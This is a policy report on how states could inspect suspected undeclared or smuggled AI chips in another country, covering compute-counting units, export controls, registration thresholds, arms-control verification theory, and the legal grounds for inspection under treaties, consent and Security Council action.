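# Inspecting suspected illicit AI compute in another state: legal grounds, evidence and the standard of suspicion

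## What counts as illicit AI compute, and what states have agreed so far

AI compute is the hardware on which developers train and run artificial intelligence models. Governments already control its export, and some researchers want states to declare and verify it too, as they do with nuclear material and certain missiles. Eventually, one state will believe that a building in another state holds unreported or smuggled hardware, and will want to look inside. No treaty today gives a state or an international body the right to carry out such an inspection.

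### Chips, clusters and data centers

An AI chip is a processor designed for the parallel arithmetic that large AI models need. The best-known examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip originally developed for video games. Operators mount several chips in a server and connect many servers with fast cables to form a cluster, so that all the chips can work on one task. A data center is the building that houses the clusters and their power supply and cooling.

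So many chips are needed mainly for training, which sets a model's internal parameters by passing huge amounts of data through it. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. One Nvidia H100, the chip the field commonly uses for comparison, would take roughly 96 years to do this at half its peak speed. Two thousand H100s sharing the work perfectly would take about two and a half weeks.

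This dependence makes hardware a candidate for rules between states. Chips have to be manufactured, shipped, powered and cooled, whereas anyone can copy a model file or an algorithm almost for free. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for verification on these physical constraints. AI chips are expensive and specialised, they come from a concentrated supply chain, and frontier development takes thousands of them. The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, and their draft treaty would halt development well below today's frontier. One can reject that aim and still accept the point about hardware, although the point depends on the current way of building AI. Better algorithms get more capability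 out of the same chips, which is why the MIRI draft restricts research too, and the authors concede that a method that needs fewer chips could make enforcement much harder.

### Counting different chips in one unit

Rules about quantity need a common unit, because a thousand old chips and a thousand new ones are very different things. The usual choice is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing capacity of one H100. The MIRI draft defines it through total processing performance (TPP), a measure that US export law also uses:

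TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers multiplied)

The factor of two is there because each step contains a multiplication and an addition. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840.

Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, judging from figures in *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. The study lists one alleged case of about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, and puts the total at about 141,000 H100e. If the other 40,000 chips count as one H100e each, the B200s account for the remaining 101,000. Another case in the same table, with a different mix of chips, gives the same ratio. At that ratio, 8,000 B200s come to about 20,000 H100e.

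The unit leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think operations per second matter more. The unit also lets them avoid defining an AI chip. No clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so their draft counts the capacity of any hardware that its owner could configure for AI.

### Two meanings of "illicit"

Hardware can be illicit because its holder failed to declare it, or because somebody obtained it in breach of an export control. The grounds for requesting an inspection would be quite different in each case, though people tend to conflate the two.

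A duty to declare would come from an agreement under which states register their large clusters. Any undeclared cluster above the agreed size would then be illicit, regardless of who made the chips or whether the owner bought them legally. No international agreement imposes such a duty as of late November 2026. Malaysia, which hosts many data centers, is preparing a national duty. Its trade minister has said that operators will have to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of GPUs they import. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), the duty will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls, and the government expects to put its data center bill to parliament in 2027. Operators would report to their own government, and the duty would not give foreign inspectors any rights.

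Export controls, by contrast, are in force now. The United States has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives one test for a controlled chip, which is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. An H100 has over three times that. Until this month, sellers needed a licence to supply about 40 countries, as well as any company headquartered in China or another state under a US arms embargo, wherever the company operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls within the US Commerce Department, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to the list of countries.

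Hardware of this second kind can be lawful where it is located. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into the country by the end of 2025. The offence is the export or onward transfer, which breaks US law. A Chinese official who learned of a data hall full of smuggled B200s might therefore find no breach of Chinese law to investigate. A foreign request to inspect that hall would amount to asking China to help enforce US law against a Chinese firm.

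A chip's status also changes over time. Nvidia designed its H20 to comply with the controls and sold it to China in large numbers. Washington began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, after which China restricted imports of the chip. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of certain other chips to China and Macau.

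The November rule goes further because it covers use as well as delivery. It requires a licence where the exporter or transferor knows that the chips will serve a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 758 H100e) to companies headquartered in China or the other listed states. Chips that an operator installed lawfully years ago can later need US authorisation if the customers change, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. An inspector who read the serial numbers of such chips would still need the date of export, the licence, and the name of whoever is renting the machines to know whether anything was wrong.

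The two meanings can conflict. A state might make its own chips and hide them, which would breach a registration duty but quite possibly not any export control. A state might also hold smuggled chips and be willing to register them. But the MIRI draft calls for serial numbers where they exist, and those could show the exporting state exactly which chips had been smuggled past its controls. Unless an agreement offered some amnesty for past smuggling, states would be penalized for declaring such chips honestly, and the hardware that most needs declaring would be the most likely to stay hidden.

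### Where to draw the registration line

A registration threshold is the size above which a state must declare a cluster. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues set it at anything over 16 H100e, hardware that cost around $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to move all such clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of their location, type, quantity and connections. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working until officials had certified their destruction. Challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits based on a specific suspicion, would back up the register.

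Sixteen H100e is a very low threshold. It covers three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building, and every supercomputer. As chips improve, fewer are needed to exceed it. At 2.5 H100e per chip, a single server with eight B200s comes to 20. Few private individuals own that much, but a university department or a mid-sized company easily could.

The paper chose the figure to fit its ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s at half their peak speed would need two years to reach that limit, long enough to make cheating unattractive. The times for larger clusters in the table below follow by division and generously assume that chips lose no efficiency as their number grows. The last column gives the paper's view of how hard such clusters are to find.

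| Cluster size (H100e) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 4 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |

A threshold of 10,000 would exempt nearly every university and most companies, and leave inspectors with a short list of large buildings to check. But an undeclared cluster just below the threshold could finish a forbidden run over a weekend. Lowering the threshold would cover more clusters but make compliance harder to check.

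The right threshold depends on what the agreement is for. If states only wanted to know about runs of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times larger, a threshold of 1,000 H100e would be enough, since a cluster of that size would need more than three years to complete one. A threshold of 16 H100e makes sense only together with MIRI's very strict training limit. MIRI itself suggests that states could start with the largest sites, covering data centers above 100,000 H100e in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the following thirty.

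Any threshold gives people a reason to split a large cluster into small ones. The MIRI draft counts chips together if they share a site, if links of more than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if they work on a common task. It also forbids states from breaking up clusters or rotating chips between sites to avoid the count. These clauses close the legal loophole, but someone would still have to notice that several small clusters were working on the same task.

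### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China, the two governments with the most at stake, announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official texts side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence", its current term for AI. Neither passage mentions chips, registers or visits. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that the arrangement is not arms control because it has no enforcement or verification mechanism. She classes it with confidence-building measures, the voluntary and non-binding steps by which Cold War rivals tried to avoid misreading each other.

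Even the incident channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents, technology policy analyst Paul Triolo told Voice of America (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). He said the two governments would then have to agree on when an incident is serious enough to share. In the same report, former US official Chris McGuire judged that the September results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship can support.

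Both sides had promised a further exchange by November. Shortly before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue there would share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he instead reported that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the talks includes that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi called for joint work to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Press accounts of the summit do not make clear whether the dialogue held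 its own session, and they report no commitment on hardware.

The new US chip rule took effect on the day the two presidents met. For now Washington is extending its own controls over AI hardware much faster than the two governments are building anything joint, and a right to inspect would have to start almost from nothing. The path from a suspicion to a response would run roughly as follows:

1. States accept inspections in principle and settle the legal ground for them.
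2. The requesting state gathers evidence about a particular site.
3. It tests that evidence against an agreed standard of suspicion.
4. A body with the authority to do so approves or rejects the visit.
5. Inspectors go in, under rules that protect unrelated secrets.
6. The parties respond to a breach, an empty hall or a locked door.

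## Whether states should accept inspections at all

A government that accepts inspections lets officials of a rival state or an international body into buildings it would rather keep closed, and in return gets the same access abroad. Few governments have agreed to this recently. AMC Insights (2026), a publication series of Uppsala University, counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor in sight.

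### What inspections would buy

Wagman argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too. Asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well (quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026). A register of clusters has the same weakness as a pause, because a state that declares everything while its rival hides a third of its chips gives away information and receives little in return.

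Inspections could be useful even if states agreed to no limits on AI development. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a weaker bargain, which it calls reciprocal warning. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above an agreed size and let the other monitor it, but both could keep developing AI. A jointly governed secretariat would compare usage records from laboratories and cloud companies with chip inventories, and would ask for access to a site when the evidence suggested a breach. This would reduce surprises, which matters because a government that learns of a huge run only afterwards may have to launch an expensive emergency programme to catch up.

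Without any checks, military planners tend to assume the worst. FAS's *Inspections Without Inspectors*, written before New START expired, warned that losing both the treaty's limits and its data exchange would increase mistrust and push nuclear planning towards worst-case scenarios. States have no such data exchange for AI, so planners already assume the worst there. An inspection can also clear an innocent state. A large building that uses a lot of power may hold only ordinary servers, and its owner has no better way to prove it than to let inspectors in.

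### What they would cost

Sovereignty is the most basic objection. A government that accepts challenge inspections must admit foreign inspectors at short notice, over the objections of the company that owns the site and probably of the government's own security services. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, covers only technical feasibility and notes that legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles may limit verification before technical ones do.

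Inspections can also expose a state to espionage, as they did in Iraq in the 1990s. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), United Nations inspectors needed access to two places to be sure that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction: Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide serious weapons work, and the security office that concealed the weapons programmes. Saddam lived in those palaces, and the same office ran his personal protection. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the visits that most threatened the regime, and high-level US officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman think this failure contributed to the 2003 war.

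Companies also have secrets to protect. How a leading laboratory connects its chips and schedules its experiments is among its most valuable knowledge, and an inspector from a rival country might take some of that knowledge home.

Finally, a state that is ahead may see no reason to help others catch up. The US defence think tank NIPP (2026) argues that China is behind in AI models and the hardware to run them, so China benefits from slowing everyone else down. NIPP also argues that applying arms control's counting and capping to AI is a category error, because AI is a general-purpose capability and states compete over its inputs. This second argument is less convincing for hardware, because compute, the first input NIPP lists, is about the easiest thing in AI to count. The first argument is strong against a cap on development but weaker against reciprocal warning, which slows nobody down.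 Daley concedes, however, that if a large enough lead brought lasting dominance, the leader would have no incentive to take part, because warning would erode its lead.

### When some level of monitoring satisfies both sides

In Coe and Vaynman's model of this conflict, one state monitors another that might secretly arm. Any deal between them has to meet two requirements.

The first is transparency, which means that cheating must not pay. Suppose that the monitored state can invest in arming at a cost *k* per period, and that the investment succeeds with probability λ. Monitoring detects the investment with probability τ. Let *G* be what successful arming would gain the state, compared with getting caught. A deal saves both sides the cost of an arms race or a war, and *S* stands for that saving, which is the most the monitor can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the model's discount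 on future payoffs, the monitored state will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The right side is the state's expected gain from cheating. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. The state loses the reward if the arming succeeds and becomes known, or if it fails and the monitor notices. If, for illustration, S = 20, G = 100, k = 2 and λ = 0.1, the expected gain from cheating is 8 and the expected loss is 2 + 18τ, so monitoring has to catch at least one attempt in three. If the state can arm twice as fast (λ = 0.2), the expected gain is 18 and the expected loss is 4 + 16τ, so monitoring has to catch nearly nine in ten.

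The second requirement is security. Through its access, the monitor also learns things it could use in a conflict, such as where to strike. The more it sees, the more it could gain by breaking the deal and using that knowledge. The monitored state, meanwhile, could refuse access and arm openly. Once these two options are together worth more than the deal's total benefits, no division of those benefits keeps both states in the deal. The security requirement therefore limits how much monitoring a deal can allow, while the transparency requirement sets the minimum.

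A deal with inspections is possible only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling. Suppose, in the invented example, that inspections thorough enough to catch more than half of all attempts would reveal too much. Any detection rate between a third and a half would then satisfy both sides in the slow case, but no rate would in the fast case. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results still hold when both states can arm, which is the relevant case for Washington and Beijing.

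In the model, if inspectors could learn nothing except whether the state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state could allow enough access to make cheating hopeless. The obstacle to agreement is that inspections also reveal other secrets. The negotiations over the 1987 treaty eliminating land-based intermediate-range missiles illustrate this. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Moscow refused, and US policy makers eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either. The talks succeeded after Washington asked for access to a single production facility and devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the details of the permitted ones.

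Two assumptions in Coe and Vaynman's model fit AI hardware badly. The first is that monitoring can miss a cheater but never produces a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would change little, but that a high rate makes deals harder to sustain, since a state that complies may be punished anyway. Searches for hidden clusters could easily produce many false alarms. The second assumption is that arms only cost money, so giving them up saves money, whereas AI clusters earn it. A cap would sacrifice some of that income, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that they do not model costly restrictions on civilian activity. A duty to register clusters preserves most of the income, so their reasoning applies better to registration than to a cap.

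### A cluster with civilian and military users

The trade-off is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how much monitoring a deal needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much an inspector might learn by accident.

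| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals that rely on intelligence or limited access |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections, at an acceptable risk | Drones, cyber weapons: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

AI chips are not among the 24 technologies because Vaynman and Volpe exclude components such as microprocessors. They say that most of the technologies they left out would count as both hard to tell apart and widely used, which would put AI chips in the dead zone. However, they add that states had little to gain from restraint in those technologies, so the absence of past agreements is weaker evidence than it seems.

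How intrusive a data center inspection must be depends largely on the rule being checked. Suppose a data center's owner rents chips to banks and to the defence ministry. The chips look the same whoever is using them, so inspectors checking a ban on military training would have to examine the workloads, including the ministry's. A cap on the size of training runs is almost as intrusive to check. Daley expects that this could require data on utilization, network traffic and the training work itself, which might reveal which facilities support national security and where a state's bottlenecks lie.

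A registration duty covers only the number of chips, their type, and how they are connected. These facts are the same whether a bank or an army rents the chips, so the difficulty of telling the two apart mostly disappears. Registration still leaves the state with some exposure, because a count shows how much computing power it could mobilize in a crisis, and a confirmed location would help anyone planning sabotage.

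A state could also exempt its military sites. Similarly, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend this, arguing that Iran might have found full access too dangerous to accept. Such an exemption would matter more for AI chips, because a truck can move a rack of servers into a military compound overnight but can't move an enrichment plant.

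### Why better monitoring can shrink the room for agreement

Daley thinks advances in technology could increase the risk that inspections expose secrets, because the tools that detect a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. A rival might infer the timing of a laboratory's experiments from a series of routine compliance reports, or the reliability of a country's computing base from outage patterns. It could also store the data and analyse it years later with better systems.

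An inspected state that fears espionage provides less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the deal use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of espionage. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis makes it easier to reach the minimum transparency needed to verify compliance, but it can also lower the maximum transparency the inspected state can safely accept.

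Daley's evidence comes from the Cold War. During the debate over a nuclear test ban, critics pointed out that a cheater could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but how practical it was depended on geology, construction and the other traces it would leave. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to the cheater and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. No instrument could settle how much doubt was acceptable or how many inspections to allow each year, a number Washington and Moscow were still haggling over in 1963. This history makes his loop plausible but does not show that it always holds. In the missile talks of the 1980s, a cleverly designed sensor helped break it.

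Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Monitoring should separate the answer to the compliance question from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to verify what the other side collected, kept and passed on. The body running the scheme would specify in advance what each method can reveal, test for leaks under repeated queries, and limit how long it stores the data. This addresses the obstacle to a deal in Coe and Vaynman's model. Daley admits that nobody knows whether it would work against a determined state. The research he cites measured and reduced leakage in six bounded tasks, which are much narrower than a whole inspection regime. Filterability also would not limit what spies and satellites collect elsewhere, and it suits data better than people, because inspectors cannot forget the layout of a hall they have walked through.

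Others put more faith in cryptography. An essay in Lawfare describes methods that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine, without showing the data. The Chinese scholar Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, likewise writes that such proofs can satisfy an outside party without revealing anything about a model's weights or training data. If these proofs work as described, they could reduce how much inspectors need to see at declared sites. But a proof about one machine cannot show that a state has no undeclared machines, which are the reason for wanting challenge inspections.

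### Relying on satellites and spies instead

States can forgo inspections and monitor each other with spies and national technical means (their own satellites and signals interception). Coe and Vaynman call such an agreement a closed deal, and many of arms control's successes have been closed deals. The naval treaties between the world wars, for example, limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so foreign governments could expect to hear about it.

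Researchers disagree about what makes closed deals possible. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but reached a similar agreement, SALT I, in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that missiles had become easier to tell apart from civilian rockets, because the armed forces now kept them in underground silos at isolated sites while civilian launch centers stayed above ground. If the second explanation is right, states that want to control compute could make lawful clusters easier to recognize without waiting for better sensors. For example, they could house them in separate, declared facilities, as the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would require.

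Remote monitoring needs no permission and reveals nothing that a rival could not already find out, but it is uncertain how much AI hardware it can detect. *How to Catch a GPU* treats facilities of 10,000 H100e as detectable from outside, but says that this figure rests on a single analysis and does not show how small a detectable facility could be, and that active concealment needs more study. A deal that relied on remote monitoring alone might therefore work for the very largest data centers, but it could hardly support a threshold of 16 H100e. Satellites also cannot read serial numbers or see how chips are connected, so a false alarm could remain unresolved for years.

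States have some options between accepting intrusive inspections and refusing inspections altogether. FAS proposes "cooperative technical means" for nuclear weapons, in which states verify limits without sending inspectors. For AI, AMC Insights concludes that adding compliance mechanisms is more feasible than making inspections more intrusive. Both suggest starting with declarations and remote checks, and keeping visits for doubts that nothing else can resolve.

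### What governments and scholars have said

Neither the US nor China appears to have said publicly whether it would admit foreign inspectors to a data center. Their official talks have dealt with much easier matters, such as the incident channel. Official US policy seeks "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (quoted in MacCarthy 2026, *How the US and China Can Step Back*). That aim is in tension with letting a rival inspect US data centers, though it does not rule out inspections.

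US officials have long considered whether to accept inspections of nuclear and conventional arms. A 1951 CIA report cited by Coe and Vaynman noted that more thorough inspections would let the Soviet Union conceal less but would also reveal more American secrets. It recommended limiting inspections, even though only inspections could assure Soviet compliance. A 1959 Soviet disarmament proposal likewise called inspections necessary and warned of what they would reveal.

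China's government already inspects AI companies at home. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that its rules for public AI services allow regulators to examine training data and algorithms. The rules do not give independent outside evaluators continuing access to a laboratory during development. Beijing accepts intrusive checks by its own officials, but that is little evidence of how it would treat foreign ones. It did show some early interest in talks. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced the AI dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit before Washington had issued any parallel statement.

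Scholars have gone further than their governments. On 24 November 2026, twelve authors from China and Western countries published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which draws lessons from past cooperation and examines how to turn broad goals for governing AI into concrete claims that can be checked. It sets out three complementary approaches, namely oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. On-site inspections would presumably belong to the first, and cryptographic methods like those Dong describes to the second. The authors write that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing, as well as engagement with public authorities and industry. They want to support dialogue before more capable systems require more ambitious measures.

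Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, also expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time. They point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents even to their own government.

### When a leader or a laggard would accept

Whether the leading state should accept inspections depends on how long it expects its lead to last and what it expects to gain from it. A government convinced that it will soon gain permanent dominance has little reason to accept any inspections. One that expects rivals to catch up, or fears a hidden project abroad, can benefit from the warning inspections provide. Daley adds that inspections are worth accepting only if an emergency response to a surprise would harm the state more than concealment would benefit it.

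Coe and Vaynman found that the United States favoured inspections in the Cold War partly because its society was already easy to observe and the Soviet Union's was not. Today, if China can already learn a good deal about American data centers from public sources, the United States could learn more than China from an equal number of visits. Inspections would then appeal to the United States but not to China, unless China got something else in return.

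The state that is behind would welcome warning of what the leader is doing, but it also has reason to hesitate, because inspections could expose how little computing power it has. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. Officials also worried that France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it. A state with less computing power than it claims would be in a similar position, and one with smuggled chips would be in a worse one. Such a state might accept inspections that came with an amnesty for past smuggling, counted hardware without examining workloads, and left it free to keep building.

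The best time for a deal would therefore be while neither side is sure that a lead will last. If one side later becomes confident that its lead will last, it would gain little from even a perfectly filtered inspection. This favours preparing early, before either government has decided whether it wants inspections. The US think tank IFP recommends something similar, with Washington using its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

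## The legal basis for inspecting a site in another state

A government needs a legal ground to inspect a data center abroad, and suspicion alone is not one. By default, a state's officials may not do official work on another state's territory without that state's permission.

### The default rule

The standard statement of this rule comes from the Lotus case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, decided in 1927. The Lotus, a French steamer, had sunk a Turkish collier on the high seas the year before, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the ship reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch, and France objected. The court held that, unless some rule permits it, a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". The permission can come from a treaty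 or from custom, meaning a practice that states generally accept as law.

Collecting evidence counts as exercising power, even if nobody makes an arrest. The court gave the example of a warship that sends an officer aboard a foreign ship on the high seas to investigate a collision. This would be unlawful because a ship on the high seas has the same status as the territory of the state whose flag it flies. Counting servers in a foreign data center without permission is much the same.

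States have far more freedom to apply their laws on their own territory, even to events that happened elsewhere. In the Lotus case, the court found no rule that stopped Turkey from trying a French officer in a Turkish court, although he had been aboard a French ship when the ships collided. Similarly, the United States can write export rules that apply to its chips abroad and prosecute a smuggler once it has him in custody, but it cannot send agents into a data center in Malaysia or China to look for the chips without that country's consent.

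Custom offers no way in either. States have no practice of opening their data centers to foreign inspectors that could have hardened into law.

### Permission in advance, by treaty

States can consent to inspections before any suspicion arises. The closest model is Article IX of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Each party may request a challenge inspection of any facility or location on another party's territory, or anywhere else under that party's jurisdiction or control. The other party must permit the inspection.

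Researchers at MIRI have drafted comparable clauses for AI, both in the agreement by Scher and colleagues and in a draft treaty that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty's article *Information Consolidation and Challenge Inspections* covers undeclared sites and remote monitoring. A workable right to inspect hidden hardware needs at least four clauses.

| Clause | Wording to build on | Without it |
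|---|---|---|
| Duty to declare | Scher and colleagues: register every cluster above 16 H100e | A hidden cluster breaks no rule |
| Right to inspect undeclared sites | Chemical Weapons Convention: any facility or location | A state can keep chips at a site missing from its list |
| Duty to grant access | Chemical Weapons Convention: parties must permit the inspection; *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: access within 24 hours | A state may lawfully lock the door |
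| Non-interference with national technical means | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: no interference and no deliberate concealment | A state may freely hide sites from satellites |

A right to inspect only declared sites would let inspectors check whether a state's list is accurate, but a cheating state would leave an illicit site off the list. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while international inspectors visited its declared facilities. AI hardware could be even harder to locate. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues plan for the possibility that developers will learn to spread one training run over many sites with little loss of efficiency. Rules would then have to cover small data centers too, which a state can put in many more places.

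The duty to grant access is useful even when a state ignores it, because refusing is itself a breach, whatever is in the building. Without that duty, a state that refuses is only exercising its rights. The duty has limits, however, because Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the inspected state protect sensitive installations and data unrelated to chemical weapons.

The clause on national technical means helps states find suspicious sites. It covers only monitoring that is consistent with international law, so it would not authorize a break-in. Remote methods still give no reliable detail about another state's computations, as Harack and colleagues explain. States would argue over the ban on deliberate concealment, because any data center's roof hides the equipment inside and an operator may have commercial reasons for building underground.

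Some of these clauses should be easier to change than others. The Convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes to its annexes. If the council of the OPCW, the Convention's inspecting organisation, recommends a change and no party objects within 90 days, the change takes effect 180 days after the parties are notified of its approval. This procedure doesn't cover the rules on challenge inspections, which can be changed only by a formal amendment that any single party can vote down. An AI agreement could make the same distinction. Its parties would need to adjust the registration threshold as chips improve, preferably faster than the chemical procedure allows. But few governments would open their data centers under access rules that others could later widen without their agreement.

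A treaty right to inspect a state's sites lasts only as long as that state remains a party. A party may leave the Chemical Weapons Convention on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must still give inspectors access during the notice period. Ninety days is ample time for an inspection, but also for cheating, since a large cluster can exceed MIRI's training limit in a day or so.

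### One-off consent

Without a treaty, a state can still ask another government to allow an inspection. That government may agree to a single visit on its own terms, and the visit is lawful as long as the inspectors keep to those terms. Even parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention may arrange inspections by mutual consent outside its formal procedure.

Permission has to come from the host state's government. A company may show foreign visitors around its data center, but it cannot authorise a foreign government to conduct an official investigation there.

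An invited visit suits an innocent state that wants to end an accusation quickly. A state with something to hide can, without breaking any rule, refuse the visit or schedule it three weeks away, which is more than enough time to empty a data hall. The requesting state can draw conclusions from a refusal, but US officials drew the wrong ones from Iraq's obstruction of inspectors.

### An order from the Security Council

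The United Nations Security Council can impose inspections on a state without its consent. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council may take measures that bind every UN member once it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

The main precedent is Iraq. The Council adopted Resolution 687 in April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. The resolution required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear weapons material, and to accept on-site inspections. Inspectors could visit the declared locations and others that the UN commission in charge designated. In November 2002, in Resolution 1441, the Council demanded immediate and unrestricted access to any site, including underground ones, and to records and vehicles.

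These powers would cover nearly everything an inspector of hidden hardware could want. But the Council granted them in unusual circumstances. Iraq had invaded a neighbour and lost a war, and it had to accept Resolution 687 before the formal ceasefire could take effect.

The Security Council has wide discretion to decide what counts as a threat to the peace, but it is uncertain whether it would see a hidden AI cluster as one. In Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, it described the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a threat to peace and required all states to control related materials. Extending that reasoning to chips that mostly run civilian services would be a much bigger step. An AI agreement could at least provide a way to bring serious cases before the Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the OPCW, requires its conference of parties to bring cases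 of particular gravity to the attention of the General Assembly and the Security Council.

The veto is a harder obstacle. A binding decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and fails if China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States votes against it. Under the Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when the Council acts under Chapter VII. A permanent member such as the United States or China can therefore block an inspection of its own data centers, or of a friendly country that hosts its companies' chips.

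### Countermeasures

No international police force enforces international law, so the law allows an injured state some self-help. A countermeasure is an act that would normally breach a state's obligations to another state, but is excused because the other state committed a breach first. The rules appear in the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles in December 2001. They are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them.

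If a party to an AI agreement left a cluster off its register, another party could respond by withholding its own declarations, freezing some of the offender's assets or suspending an agreement on flights. In its commentary on the articles, the International Law Commission (2001) explains that a countermeasure need not concern the same subject as the breach, though a related one is more likely to be proportionate. The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. Its measure must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible, because the only permitted purpose is to make the other state comply. The measure may not target third states.

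States can also agree to restrict countermeasures. A member of the World Trade Organization, for example, needs the organisation's authorisation before it suspends trade concessions to another member that has not complied with a ruling. An AI agreement could contain a similar rule, so that a dispute over one site would not lead every party to stop declaring its chips.

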